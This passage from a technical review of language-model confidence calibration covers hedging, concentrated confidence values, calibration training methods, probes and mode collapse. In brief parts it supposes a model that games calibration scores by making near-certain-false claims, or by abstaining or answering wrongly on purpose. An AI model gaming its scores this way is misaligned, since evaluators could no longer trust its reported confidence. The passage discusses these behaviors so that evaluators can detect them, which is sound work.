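Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested this in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* on claims about small computer programs, such as "this program matches at least 2 of 8 input-output points". A simple statistical model gave each claim a probability. They then ran the programs to settle 1,920 claims and refitted the model on the results. Over twelve rounds, the reliability term fell from 0.0064 to 0.0039 and resolution rose from 0.051 to 0.101. The rise in resolution was about 20 times the fall in the reliability term, and far too large to come from sampling noise. In a replication with a much larger set of possible programs, resolution rose by 70% and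 the reliability term improved again.

So learning from settled outcomes doesn't have to make forecasts vaguer. But this experiment was a favorable case, because refitting a predictor on more outcomes is a direct way to improve its sorting. The experiment didn't train a language model with reinforcement learning, and the predictor couldn't choose its claims. A model that could choose might make only claims that are almost certain to be false. If 2% of those claims came true, the model would score 0.02 by always forecasting 2%, but its resolution would be zero.

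Results for language models are mixed. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with RLCR on BigMath, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.82. The Brier score was 0.153, while a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy would have scored 0.222, so resolution was at least 0.069. On the original HotpotQA questions, with all their sources, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.12, but AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58. The Brier score of 0.236 was slightly worse than the 0.227 from a constant forecast. On these questions, training mainly lowered the model's stated confidence and raised its accuracy, without making its confidence more informative.

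### Measurements for each kind of hedging

| Behavior | What the usual scores show | Measurement that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shades its forecasts but keeps their order | Worse reliability term, same AUROC | A recalibration slope above 1 |
| States the base rate for everything | Perfect calibration, no resolution | Comparisons, token probabilities or probes |
| Abstains or answers wrongly on purpose | Often better Brier score, ECE and AUROC | Accuracy by difficulty, and required answers |
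| Adds cautious wording | No change | How often the caution appears with right and wrong answers |

Shaded forecasts are the easiest form of hedging to detect. Suppose checkpoint D made calibrated forecasts of 70% for half of its questions and 10% for the rest, but now moves both halfway to the base rate of 40%, giving 55% and 25%. Logistic recalibration fits a slope of 2.3 and restores the original forecasts, which lowers the Brier score from 0.173 to 0.150. If a model is calibrated and really doesn't know more than its forecasts show, recalibration leaves them unchanged.

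If a model abstains, the evaluator can ask the same questions again and require an answer. Suppose the model abstains on 100 open-ended questions, then gets 40 right when it has to answer. If it had said it had almost no chance of answering them correctly, it was underconfident. If it had only said "I don't know", whether abstaining was reasonable depends on the scoring rule in its instructions. With a 40% chance of being right, it makes sense to abstain if wrong answers are heavily penalized, but not if they carry no penalty. The evaluator should also compare the model's accuracy when required to answer with that of an earlier checkpoint, in case training has made it worse at answering.

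Cautious wording requires a separate test because the Brier score depends only on the stated number. The evaluator can compare how often right and wrong answers include warnings. If the rate is 80% for both, the warnings don't help users decide which answers to trust. The evaluator can also hide the stated number, have readers estimate the model's confidence from the wording, and score their estimates against the outcomes. If readers estimate 50% for answers where the model states 80% and is right 80% of the time, the wording is too cautious.

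Language models can do this marking, but they may differ in what they count as caution or abstention. Two judge models marked the replies Gemma gave to hard questions after it was trained with the doubled penalty. One counted 67% as abstentions and the other 84%. The evaluator should therefore use the same judge for every checkpoint and check a sample of its decisions by hand.

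## Confidence concentrated on a few values

Confidence concentration means that a model states only a few confidence values across questions of very different difficulty. A hedging model might write 60% beside every answer, and an overconfident one might write 95%. Neither value helps a user decide which answers to distrust. A model can also concentrate its confidence without being overconfident, since its values may be right on average, and without hedging, since they may be high.

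A count of the values can understate this concentration, because a model may use some of them only once or twice. Researchers therefore also compute an effective number of values, exp(−Σ s ln s), where s is the share of answers that get a given value. If a model states 90% confidence in 60% of its answers, 95% in 30% and 80% in 10%, the effective number is about 2.5. A model that used two values equally often would have an effective number of 2.

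A model can use only a few confidence values with little loss of resolution if it assigns them to the right questions. Checkpoint D wrote only 70% and 10%, yet its resolution was nine times A's. If a model's true chances of being right were spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding each one to the nearest of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would keep 96% of the resolution. Resolution is low when right and wrong answers get the same values at about the same rates.

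### Moving the favorite numbers

Suppose a checkpoint gets 60% of its answers right. It states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 95% in the rest, regardless of which are right, so its ECE is 0.325. A later checkpoint with the same accuracy states 55% and 65%, also arbitrarily. ECE falls to 0.05 and the Brier score falls from 0.346 to 0.243, but AUROC stays at 0.5. A calibration reward favors this change, and the model only has to learn its overall accuracy to make it.

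The new confidence values are also well calibrated only for questions of similar difficulty. On a harder set where the model gets 30% right, the later checkpoint's ECE would be 0.30.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), much of the improvement was of this kind. The researchers used four calibration rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter agent in TextWorld, a text-based game environment. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while its success rate was 5.7% per step. An agent that always wrote 47.5% would have a Brier score of 0.228. Always writing 8.2% would lower the score to 0.054, even though the agent still couldn't tell good steps from bad ones. The researchers therefore rely on other evidence of discrimination, including AUROC early in each task. It rose by between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 0.02 in a control run that rewarded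 only the format of the reply. The control's gain could be due to chance.

### Training from a narrow range

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang and colleagues tracked this process during training. They first sampled ten responses per problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of mathematics problems. All three models mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%.

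They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, whose reward includes the Brier score. ECE fell from 24–26% to 8–14% during training across RLCR and two other methods with calibration rewards, CoCA and DCPO. AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.73 to 0.64–0.68. The eight responses sampled for each question contained fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values on average.

The finished RLCR model barely adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the test. From MATH500 to the harder MinervaMath, its accuracy fell by 39.1 percentage points, from 90.8% to 51.8%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7 points. It was somewhat underconfident on MATH500 and overconfident by 23 points on MinervaMath. RLCR had still halved the original model's ECE on MinervaMath, from 47.7% to 23.1%. AUROC there rose only from 0.608 to 0.616, so nearly all of the improvement came from lower confidence and higher accuracy.

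### Why rare values stay rare

Wang and colleagues explain the narrow range by the way reinforcement learning updates a model. Suppose that after a given answer, the model writes confidence value cᵢ with probability πᵢ. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward for that value, leaving out the mark for correctness, is

uᵢ = −p(1 − p) − (cᵢ − p)².

Let J be the average of these rewards, weighted by the probabilities πᵢ. The network computes a raw score ηᵢ for each value and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. Differentiating J gives

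∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

The update for a value is therefore proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose p is 40%, and the model writes 90% in 99 of 100 responses and 40% in the other one. The update toward 40% has size 0.0025. If the model wrote both values equally often, the update would be 0.0625, or 25 times as large. A group of eight responses has only an 8% chance of containing the rare value.

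Training shifts a model between values much more easily when both are already common. If the model wrote 95% and 85% equally often for the same answer, the update toward 85% would be 0.025, ten times the update toward the rare but correct 40%. Training can therefore lower the confidence a model usually states without teaching it to use new values.

The narrow range also limits the score. If a model never writes a value below 80%, its expected Brier score on an answer with a 40% chance of being right is at least 0.16 worse than if it had written 40%.

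The derivation explains a slow start better than a permanent failure. Each successful update makes the rare value slightly more common, which makes the next update larger, so a long enough run might overcome the slow start. These runs lasted 160 steps. The formula also treats the scores for each answer as independent, but a real network shares its weights across questions, so learning to write 40% on one question can make that answer more common on others.

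### Widening the range first

If reinforcement learning can't easily find new confidence values, developers can teach them to the model beforehand. Wang and colleagues' method, CalibSFT, does this in a fine-tuning stage. They sampled 50 responses to each training problem and replaced the confidence in each response with a target. The target is halfway between the problem's success rate and the response's result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%.

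Most of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. They trained the model on the confidence in all these examples but on the reasoning only in the correct ones, so it wouldn't learn to imitate mistakes.

The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics problems.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Effective number of values |
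|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 34.36% | 0.719 | not reported |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.2% | 31.52% | 0.732 | not reported |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 14.23% | 0.799 | not reported |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 14.46% | 0.824 | 6.9 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 8.59% | 0.863 | 49.4 |

Starting from CalibSFT also improved the average ECE and AUROC of the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. On eight sets of general questions, it lowered RLCR's ECE from 31.2% to 18.2% but raised its AUROC only from 0.694 to 0.713.

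It's less clear that the wider range caused the improvement. CalibSFT also teaches the model which of its responses were right, and that could help by itself. When the researchers left out the step that balances the targets, the fine-tuned model used only 3.3 effective values instead of 29.9, yet its AUROC was slightly higher (0.817 against 0.799). They argue that the extra values help in the later reinforcement learning, but they compared these models before that stage.

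A test with coarser scales also suggests that the number of values matters less than how the model uses them. With CalibSFT, an RLCR model that could state only a digit from 0 to 9 had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.818 for an ordinary RLCR model that could state any whole percentage.

Balancing the targets can also make the model underconfident. After CalibSFT alone, the model got 94.6% of GSM8K's school math problems right, but its ECE rose from 3% to 31%. With so few wrong answers, an error that large must reflect underconfidence. RLCR then brought the ECE back to 3%.

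### Why the training curve and the final table disagree

RLCR's final AUROC of 0.824 is well above the original model's 0.719, although the training curve shows no increase in AUROC. The two results probably cover different questions. During training, Wang and colleagues kept only questions for which some of the eight responses were right and others wrong. They don't state which questions the curve covers, but if it comes from these training batches, it leaves out the questions that the model always or never solves. The final tests include those questions, which are the easiest to rate.

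An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model always solves a third of the questions, never solves another third, and answers the remaining, mixed questions correctly half the time. It states 90% confidence on the first group, 20% on the second and 55% on the mixed questions. Its AUROC is 0.94 across all questions but 0.5 on the mixed ones, where right and wrong answers get the same confidence. If training taught the model to recognize the questions it always or never solves, the final score would rise while a curve for the mixed questions stayed flat.

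So RLCR probably did improve the model's ability to tell easy problems from hard ones on some tests, such as AIME 2024, where AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.94. But the filter can't explain the flat result on MinervaMath, because that test included every question.

### Models that almost always write 95% or more

Some models use a narrow range of confidence values even without calibration training. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. The models had to give an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100%. Cacioli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

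On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their replies, although most models got between 59% and 76% of the questions right. Two models never stated less than 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and almost all of the separation between right and wrong answers came from the few replies with lower confidence. A user couldn't pick out the least certain fifth of the answers to check, because far more than four-fifths had nearly the same stated confidence.

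Offering ten verbal categories instead of a percentage didn't help. With that prompt, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, so the prompt disrupted their answers. Cacioli used one numerical prompt at temperature zero, and a different prompt might produce a wider range of confidence values. Other researchers have found more graded confidence in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B.

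Training with a right-or-wrong reward can narrow the range further. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which means the standard deviation fell from about 8 percentage points to 3.

### Teaching a model to report repeated samples

Saturated models seldom write low numbers, and one remedy is to train them on examples that include low numbers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, then fine-tuned the model to state a confidence based on how many were right. The target ranged from 5% for no right answers to 95% for ten. Cacioli calls this count self-consistency, but computing it requires the answer key, unlike measuring agreement among samples.

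The pre-registered version failed. It used only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. Nearly all of these had high targets, and the model learned to keep writing high numbers. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

After seeing the failure, Cacioli made an exploratory change and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets. But the successful model wrote only two values on almost all of 1,000 new questions, 95% for about half and 5% for the rest. It was right 77% of the time when it wrote 95%, and 22% of the time when it wrote 5%.

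This model's confidence is heavily concentrated on a few values. It is overconfident when its stated confidence is high and underconfident when it is low, yet its numbers distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A lookup table could therefore correct them by replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22%. The same table would do almost nothing for the original model, which wrote nearly the same number for everything. Training also lowered accuracy from 57% to 50%.

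In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi and colleagues set the confidence in each training response to the actual share of Qwen3-14B's 20 sampled answers that matched it. They then fine-tuned the base version of the model on these responses. On three sets of factual questions not used in training, AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.753 and ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.236. Agreement among samples therefore carries some information that a model can learn to state in a single reply.

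### Similar calibration, twice the resolution

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three confidence signals in five Qwen2.5 models: stated confidence, agreement among ten samples, and a linear probe on the network's internal state before it answered. They pre-registered the prediction that agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst. Across all the test questions, ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement and 0.037 for the probe. The differences were within the range of chance, so the prediction failed.

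Those figures cover a somewhat different set of questions for each signal. Ghosh and colleagues also applied Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score to the 842 questions that had all three signals. The models got 28% of these right, so the uncertainty term is 0.202. The skill score is calculated from their figures.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
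| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 15% |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 25% |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 28% |

Agreement has twice the ECE of stated confidence here, but also twice the resolution. The higher resolution lowers its Brier score by 0.032, while its worse reliability raises it by only 0.006, so agreement has the best Brier score. The signal with the lowest ECE is the least informative one.

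Stated confidence has a low ECE here because it stays near the base rate. The values were recalibrated separately for each combination of model and question set, and in nine of the ten combinations they never exceed 50%. Before recalibration, when the models had to give a percentage, they gave 90% or more in 87% of replies. Recalibration moved this narrow range closer to the base rate without widening it much.

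Even the resolution of 0.032 may overstate how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Some combinations of model and question set had much higher accuracy than others. A signal that gave only each combination's accuracy would therefore have positive resolution across all 842 questions, even though it couldn't distinguish between any two questions within a combination.

The percentages also conflicted with the models' decisions. In another version of the task, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and passing earned 0, so answering made sense only if the chance of being right was above two-thirds. The models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence.

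### Is the information absent or unreported?

A model could state a narrow range of confidence values because it has no better information about whether its answers are correct, or because it has better information that doesn't reach the text. In the second case, another way of measuring the model's confidence should give a higher AUROC for the same answers.

The simplest alternative is to use the probabilities of the digits instead of the printed number. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* for Qwen3-8B before and after several kinds of training, averaging over the numbers the model might have written. The table shows their results for mathematics alongside results from studies that used other readouts. For Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli also fitted a probe and measured the entropy of the first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many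 tokens.

| Model and questions | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of other readout |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.644 | 0.765 (digits) |
| The same after GRPO | 0.775 | 0.864 (digits) |
| The same after RLCR | 0.831 | 0.852 (digits) |
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.554 | 0.701 (entropy), 0.805 (probe) |
| Qwen3-14B, factual questions from NQ-open | 0.705 | 0.826 (probe) |
| An 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, real events | 0.758 | 0.756 (probe) |

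Before calibration training, the digit probabilities contained a good deal of information that was missing from the printed numbers. After RLCR, they added little. Wang and colleagues found the same for their RLCR model, where using digit probabilities raised AUROC only from 0.824 to 0.836. RLCR may therefore work partly by getting the model to write down information it already had. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model's internal states before and after calibration training. It argues that the pretrained model already has a weak confidence signal, and that training mainly changes the late step that turns this signal into words.

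Better ranking doesn't make the confidence numbers accurate. Averaging over digits lowered the untrained Qwen3-8B's ECE only from 0.472 to 0.442, because the model put nearly all of the probability on high numbers.

Fan and colleagues go further and drop the printed number. In their method, the confidence is the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it directly toward the outcomes. On mathematics, this gave 372 usable thresholds for accepting or rejecting answers, compared with 15 for RLCR. Among the most confident 80% of each model's answers, 96% were right for their model and 91% for RLCR. Part of this gap arises because their model also solved more problems.

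The last row of the table comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). The probe ranked forecasts no better than the model's stated probabilities did, but its ECE was 0.044 against their 0.093. The stated probabilities were distorted, but the probe added no information about which forecasts would be right, so a recalibration map might have done as well.

### What probes can show

A probe can beat stated confidence just by recognizing kinds of question that tend to be hard. Ghosh and colleagues checked for this with probes that predicted whether the model's samples would disagree. On factual questions, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe in 9 of 11 cases. The comparison used the earliest layer where the probe worked.

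*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) also finds less hidden knowledge than earlier studies suggested. In its tests of how well models verify answers, most of the probes' advantage could be recovered from the models' output probabilities. The models were too strongly biased toward one verdict, and moving the threshold corrected this without using internal states. Probes added only 0.008 to 0.076 to the AUROC beyond what such corrections could recover.

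Stronger evidence comes from training the model to state the probe's scores as its confidence. Xi and colleagues fitted a probe on trivia questions, replaced the confidence numbers in Qwen3-14B's own responses with the probe's scores, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited responses. On the three other question sets, AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783 and ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Fine-tuning on the same responses with their original numbers left ECE at 0.522. Because the probe and the fine-tuning used only trivia questions, the model can't simply have memorized which of the new questions were hard.

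Xi and colleagues also tried each question's measured success rate as the target. The success rate was a more accurate estimate than the probe's score, but training on it produced a worse model, with an AUROC of 0.747 and an ECE of 0.227 on the other sets. They suggest that a model can learn to report the probe's score because the model's internal state determines that score. Success rates also vary for reasons that the state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorize that variation for each training question.

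Some information does seem to be missing from the model. The probe mainly separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. In a multiple-choice test, Xi and colleagues found that every measure of confidence stayed high when the model chose the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. The probe still gave these wrong answers an average score of 67%. Wider ranges and better readouts can't fix such errors if nothing in the model marks them as doubtful.

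## Mode collapse: when sampled answers converge

A language model asked many times to name a random city may give the same answer nearly every time. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile". Mode collapse means that a model's sampled answers concentrate on one or a few outputs, whereas an earlier checkpoint's answers varied more.

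Samples can agree more because the model has improved, as when a model that used to give four different answers to 17 × 24 now always gives 408. Lowering the temperature also makes samples agree more without changing the model, so the evaluator should sample every checkpoint at the same temperature, preferably 1, where the frequencies of answers follow the model's own probabilities. Confidence concentration is different from both, since a model could write "90%" beside a hundred different answers, or always give the same answer with varying confidence.

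### Higher accuracy from a worse distribution

Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and later tests show that 60 have disease A and 40 have disease B. An early checkpoint samples its diagnoses in those proportions, so it is right 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A later checkpoint always diagnoses A and is right 60% of the time.

The evaluator can also treat each checkpoint's sampling frequencies as a forecast. The two-outcome Brier score adds the squared errors for A and B, so it is twice the score used in earlier sections. The early checkpoint scores 0.32 on a patient with A and 0.72 on a patient with B, which averages 0.48. The later checkpoint scores 0 on a patient with A and 2 on a patient with B, which averages 0.80. It is 8 points more accurate, but its sampling frequencies no longer show any uncertainty about the 40 patients it misdiagnoses.

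A right-or-wrong reward favors this change. If the model says A with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q is 1. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about evaluation. If a score counts only the probability given to the actual outcome, a model gets the best score by always predicting the most frequent outcome.

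Someone who can ask only once does better with the later checkpoint. But sampling the early checkpoint many times and taking the most common answer would also give A, and would show that B is a serious possibility.

### Scoring samples against the truth

Before counting answers, the evaluator has to group those that mean the same thing. Otherwise a model that stops alternating between "Paris" and "It's Paris" would seem to have collapsed. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. For most mathematics prompts, a program extracted the final answer. For the rest, another language model reduced each reply to a short answer and grouped equivalent answers. The share of samples in the largest group served as the model's confidence in that answer.

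Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered without first reasoning were nearly always well calibrated by this measure. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the logarithmic score used in pretraining. If a model gave its most common answer 70% of the time but that answer was right only 60% of the time, giving it less often would lower the training loss. The model can learn this correction if it can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer. In one family of Mistral models, the supervised version stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated.

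With few samples, the frequencies are noisy, which raises the Brier score of a varied model but not of a collapsed one. With two samples per patient, the early checkpoint's expected score is 0.72 instead of 0.48. With one sample it is 0.96, worse than the later checkpoint's 0.80. Weather forecasters have the same problem when they run a model several times and treat the results as a distribution. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes that uncorrected scores reward overconfidence and that "fair" scores adjust for the number of runs.

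The correction for sampled answers is simple. Let P(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and let y be the true answer. The Brier reward is

2P(y) − Σ P(x)²,

which equals 1 minus the Brier score summed over all possible answers. The last sum is the probability that two independent samples match. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, give an estimate of the reward from M samples that is right on average for any M of at least 2:

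2 × (share of samples that are right) − (share of pairs that match).

Suppose 6 of 10 sampled answers are A, 4 are B, and the truth is A. Of the 45 pairs of answers, 15 match on A and 6 on B. The estimated reward is 1.2 − 21/45 = 0.73, which gives a Brier score of 0.27. Without the correction, the score would be 0.32. Estimates for single questions are rough, so only the average over many questions is informative. With two samples, for example, one right and one wrong answer get the same reward as two right answers.

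Sampling noise also matters when the samples supply the outcome instead of the forecast, as when an evaluator compares a model's stated confidence with its success rate over k sampled answers. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if m is the measured success rate, subtracting m(1 − m)/(k − 1) from the squared error removes the bias from this noise. The correction is the same for every confidence method tested on the same samples, so it doesn't change how the methods rank, but it differs between checkpoints. With ten samples, the noise adds an average of 0.025 to the squared error for a question that a model gets right half the time, and nothing for one it always gets right or always gets wrong. An uncorrected comparison therefore favors the collapsed checkpoint here too.

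### One try and several tries

Another way to detect lost variety is to compare accuracy on one try with pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries. The unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no right answer. For example, if 2 of 16 samples are right, 1,001 of the 1,820 possible groups of four contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 45%.

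The table compares four ways of diagnosing the patients:

| Diagnoses | Right on one try | Right within five tries | Two-outcome Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 52% | 96% | 0.48 |
| Always A | 60% | 60% | 0.80 |
| A or B by coin toss | 50% | 97% | 0.50 |
| Always the right disease | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A collapsed model gains nothing from further tries. But pass@k isn't a proper score, since the coin toss beats the calibrated model over five tries without using any information about which disease is more common. Scattered guessing can produce a high pass@k, particularly when there are few possible answers.

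The second and fourth rows also show why a diversity measure that doesn't use the true answers can't distinguish collapse from learning. Both models give the same diagnosis every time for any one patient, so any measure of variety among samples falls to its minimum for both. One model's samples no longer reflect a real uncertainty, while the other model has resolved that uncertainty, perhaps by learning to read a scan.

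### Where in post-training variety falls

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared training stages by testing 13 public Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt and measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning, using a model that turns each text into a vector. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

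| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models' supervised examples all came from two other reasoning models, while the Instruct models learned from a broader set of sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steeper early fall in variety to its narrow data. That is plausible, but comparing the two lines doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think checkpoint and recovered some of the variety that Think had already lost.

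RL-Zero kept its variety, but its versions solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on one try, compared with 93% for the final Think model. The base model, RL-Zero and the later models all solved 94% to 97% of the problems within 16 tries. On these problems, post-training mostly made right answers more reliable, and much of the lost variety consisted of errors.

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again using only correct outputs, to separate the loss of wrong answers from other narrowing. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% did. Even narrowing among correct outputs may be harmless. A mathematics problem has one correct final answer, so correct solutions differ only in how they reach it.

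Majority voting measures more directly what repeated samples add. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by 0.4 points. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often a popular misconception.

### Whether the missing answers are still there

If training had only sharpened the distribution, a higher temperature could restore the missing answers. If a tuned model answers A in 95% of the patients' samples and B in 5%, a temperature of about 7 would return the split to 60/40. This might work for a one-letter answer, but applying the same temperature to every token of a longer reply would produce nonsense.

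Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied this problem in 14 models, partly with tasks whose valid answers they could list, such as naming a random US state. Raising the temperature made rare valid answers more likely, but it moved even more probability to the many invalid ones. For US states, the valid tokens ranked above the invalid ones, so a cutoff at exactly the right rank recovered full variety, but the usual cutoff rules didn't cut there. In open-ended writing, valid and invalid tokens were mixed together in the ranking, so no cutoff could separate them.

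An evaluator can also ask directly for the missing answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models toward one side of questions about cultural values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. With supervised fine-tuning, it took only a small fraction of the first pass through the data for the models to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training went on, they became less able to argue for or choose the other side on request.

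When the model failed to follow such a request, it usually also couldn't recognize which option matched the requested side. Further training on recognition alone restored much of its ability to follow requests but left its default answers mostly unchanged. The experiment doesn't measure accuracy, because these questions have no true answer, but it shows that a model can stop giving an answer by default well before it becomes unable to give it. For the patients, an evaluator could ask the collapsed checkpoint what else the illness might be.

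### Why reward favors one of several good answers

A right-or-wrong reward can narrow a model's answers even when several are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this for a model with a separate adjustable score for each answer. If p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward, then under ideal training

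rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

Suppose a model gives right answer A 30% of the time, an equally right answer B 20% of the time and wrong answers the rest of the time. Both right answers have an a of 0.5, so the rate is (0.3 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.05, and A's lead grows only because A was more common to begin with. If there is only one wrong answer, solving the equations gives 62% for A and 28% for B when errors have fallen to 10%, and 82% for A and 17% for B when errors reach 1%.

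Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable and say the ratio grows exponentially, which overstates its speed when the answers are equally good. The push toward A weakens as the model makes fewer errors, and in this example it is about an eighth of its original strength when the error rate falls to 1%. If the model never made errors, nothing would favor either answer. With a KL penalty, equally rewarded answers would keep their starting ratio at the optimum, but some developers leave this penalty out of RLVR, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3.

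Collapse can also happen when one answer is easier to reach. In a small grid world, Sinha and colleagues set up two goals with the same reward, with 35 paths leading to the first and 7 to the second. A model trained with GRPO found both goals early on but ended up going almost only to the first, despite an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such bonuses aren't enough, and instead adds a term to GRPO that pulls the sampled answers toward a target distribution.

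### Reweighting the reward

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by its share of the sampled group. If 6 of 8 samples give A, 2 give B and both are right, each A sample earns 1.33 and each B sample earns 4, so each answer earns 8 in total regardless of how common it is. In the ideal case, training then settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its expected reward. For the patients, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, so the model would return to the true proportions.

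They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured the share of all valid solutions that appeared among the trained model's samples. That share rose from 16% with ordinary GRPO to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules for genetics. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, though, it ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the limit on how much a rare answer's reward could grow.

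A developer might instead use the estimated Brier reward described above. Each sample would earn 2 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the share of the other samples in its group that match it. The group's average reward would equal the unbiased estimate. But Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO distorts rewards of this kind even without dividing by the standard deviation, the step that causes overconfidence in forecasts.

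If a group has two samples and they match, both receive the same penalty, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Only the reward for being right remains, so GRPO trains the model to say A every time. Larger groups restore part of the penalty. By Gao and colleagues' formula, a model diagnosing the patients would end up answering A 80% of the time with four samples per group and 73% with eight. The figure would stay above 70% however large the group, although the correct value is 60%.

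Tripling the matching penalty would fix the result for groups of four, but no multiplier works for groups of two. Gao and colleagues instead credit each sample with the change it makes to the group's average reward. They tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce the distribution of human answers to opinion surveys, with two samples per question. Before training, the squared distance from the human distribution was 0.20. Training with GRPO raised it to 0.49, and the model collapsed onto the majority's answer. Training with the corrected method instead lowered it from 0.20 to 0.08. Survey shares measure opinion, not truth, but the same mathematics applies to outcomes that occur with known frequencies.

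### Stating several answers at once

A model can also learn to give several answers in one reply, each with its own probability. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to train Qwen3-8B to reason once and then list three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the three confidences.

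They compared it with an ordinary RLCR model sampled three times. The tests were DDXPlus, which asks for plausible diagnoses; a version of HotpotQA with needed paragraphs removed; and MBPP, a set of programming tasks. "Coverage" is their measure of how many right answers a set of three contains. The other columns concern only the model's top answer.

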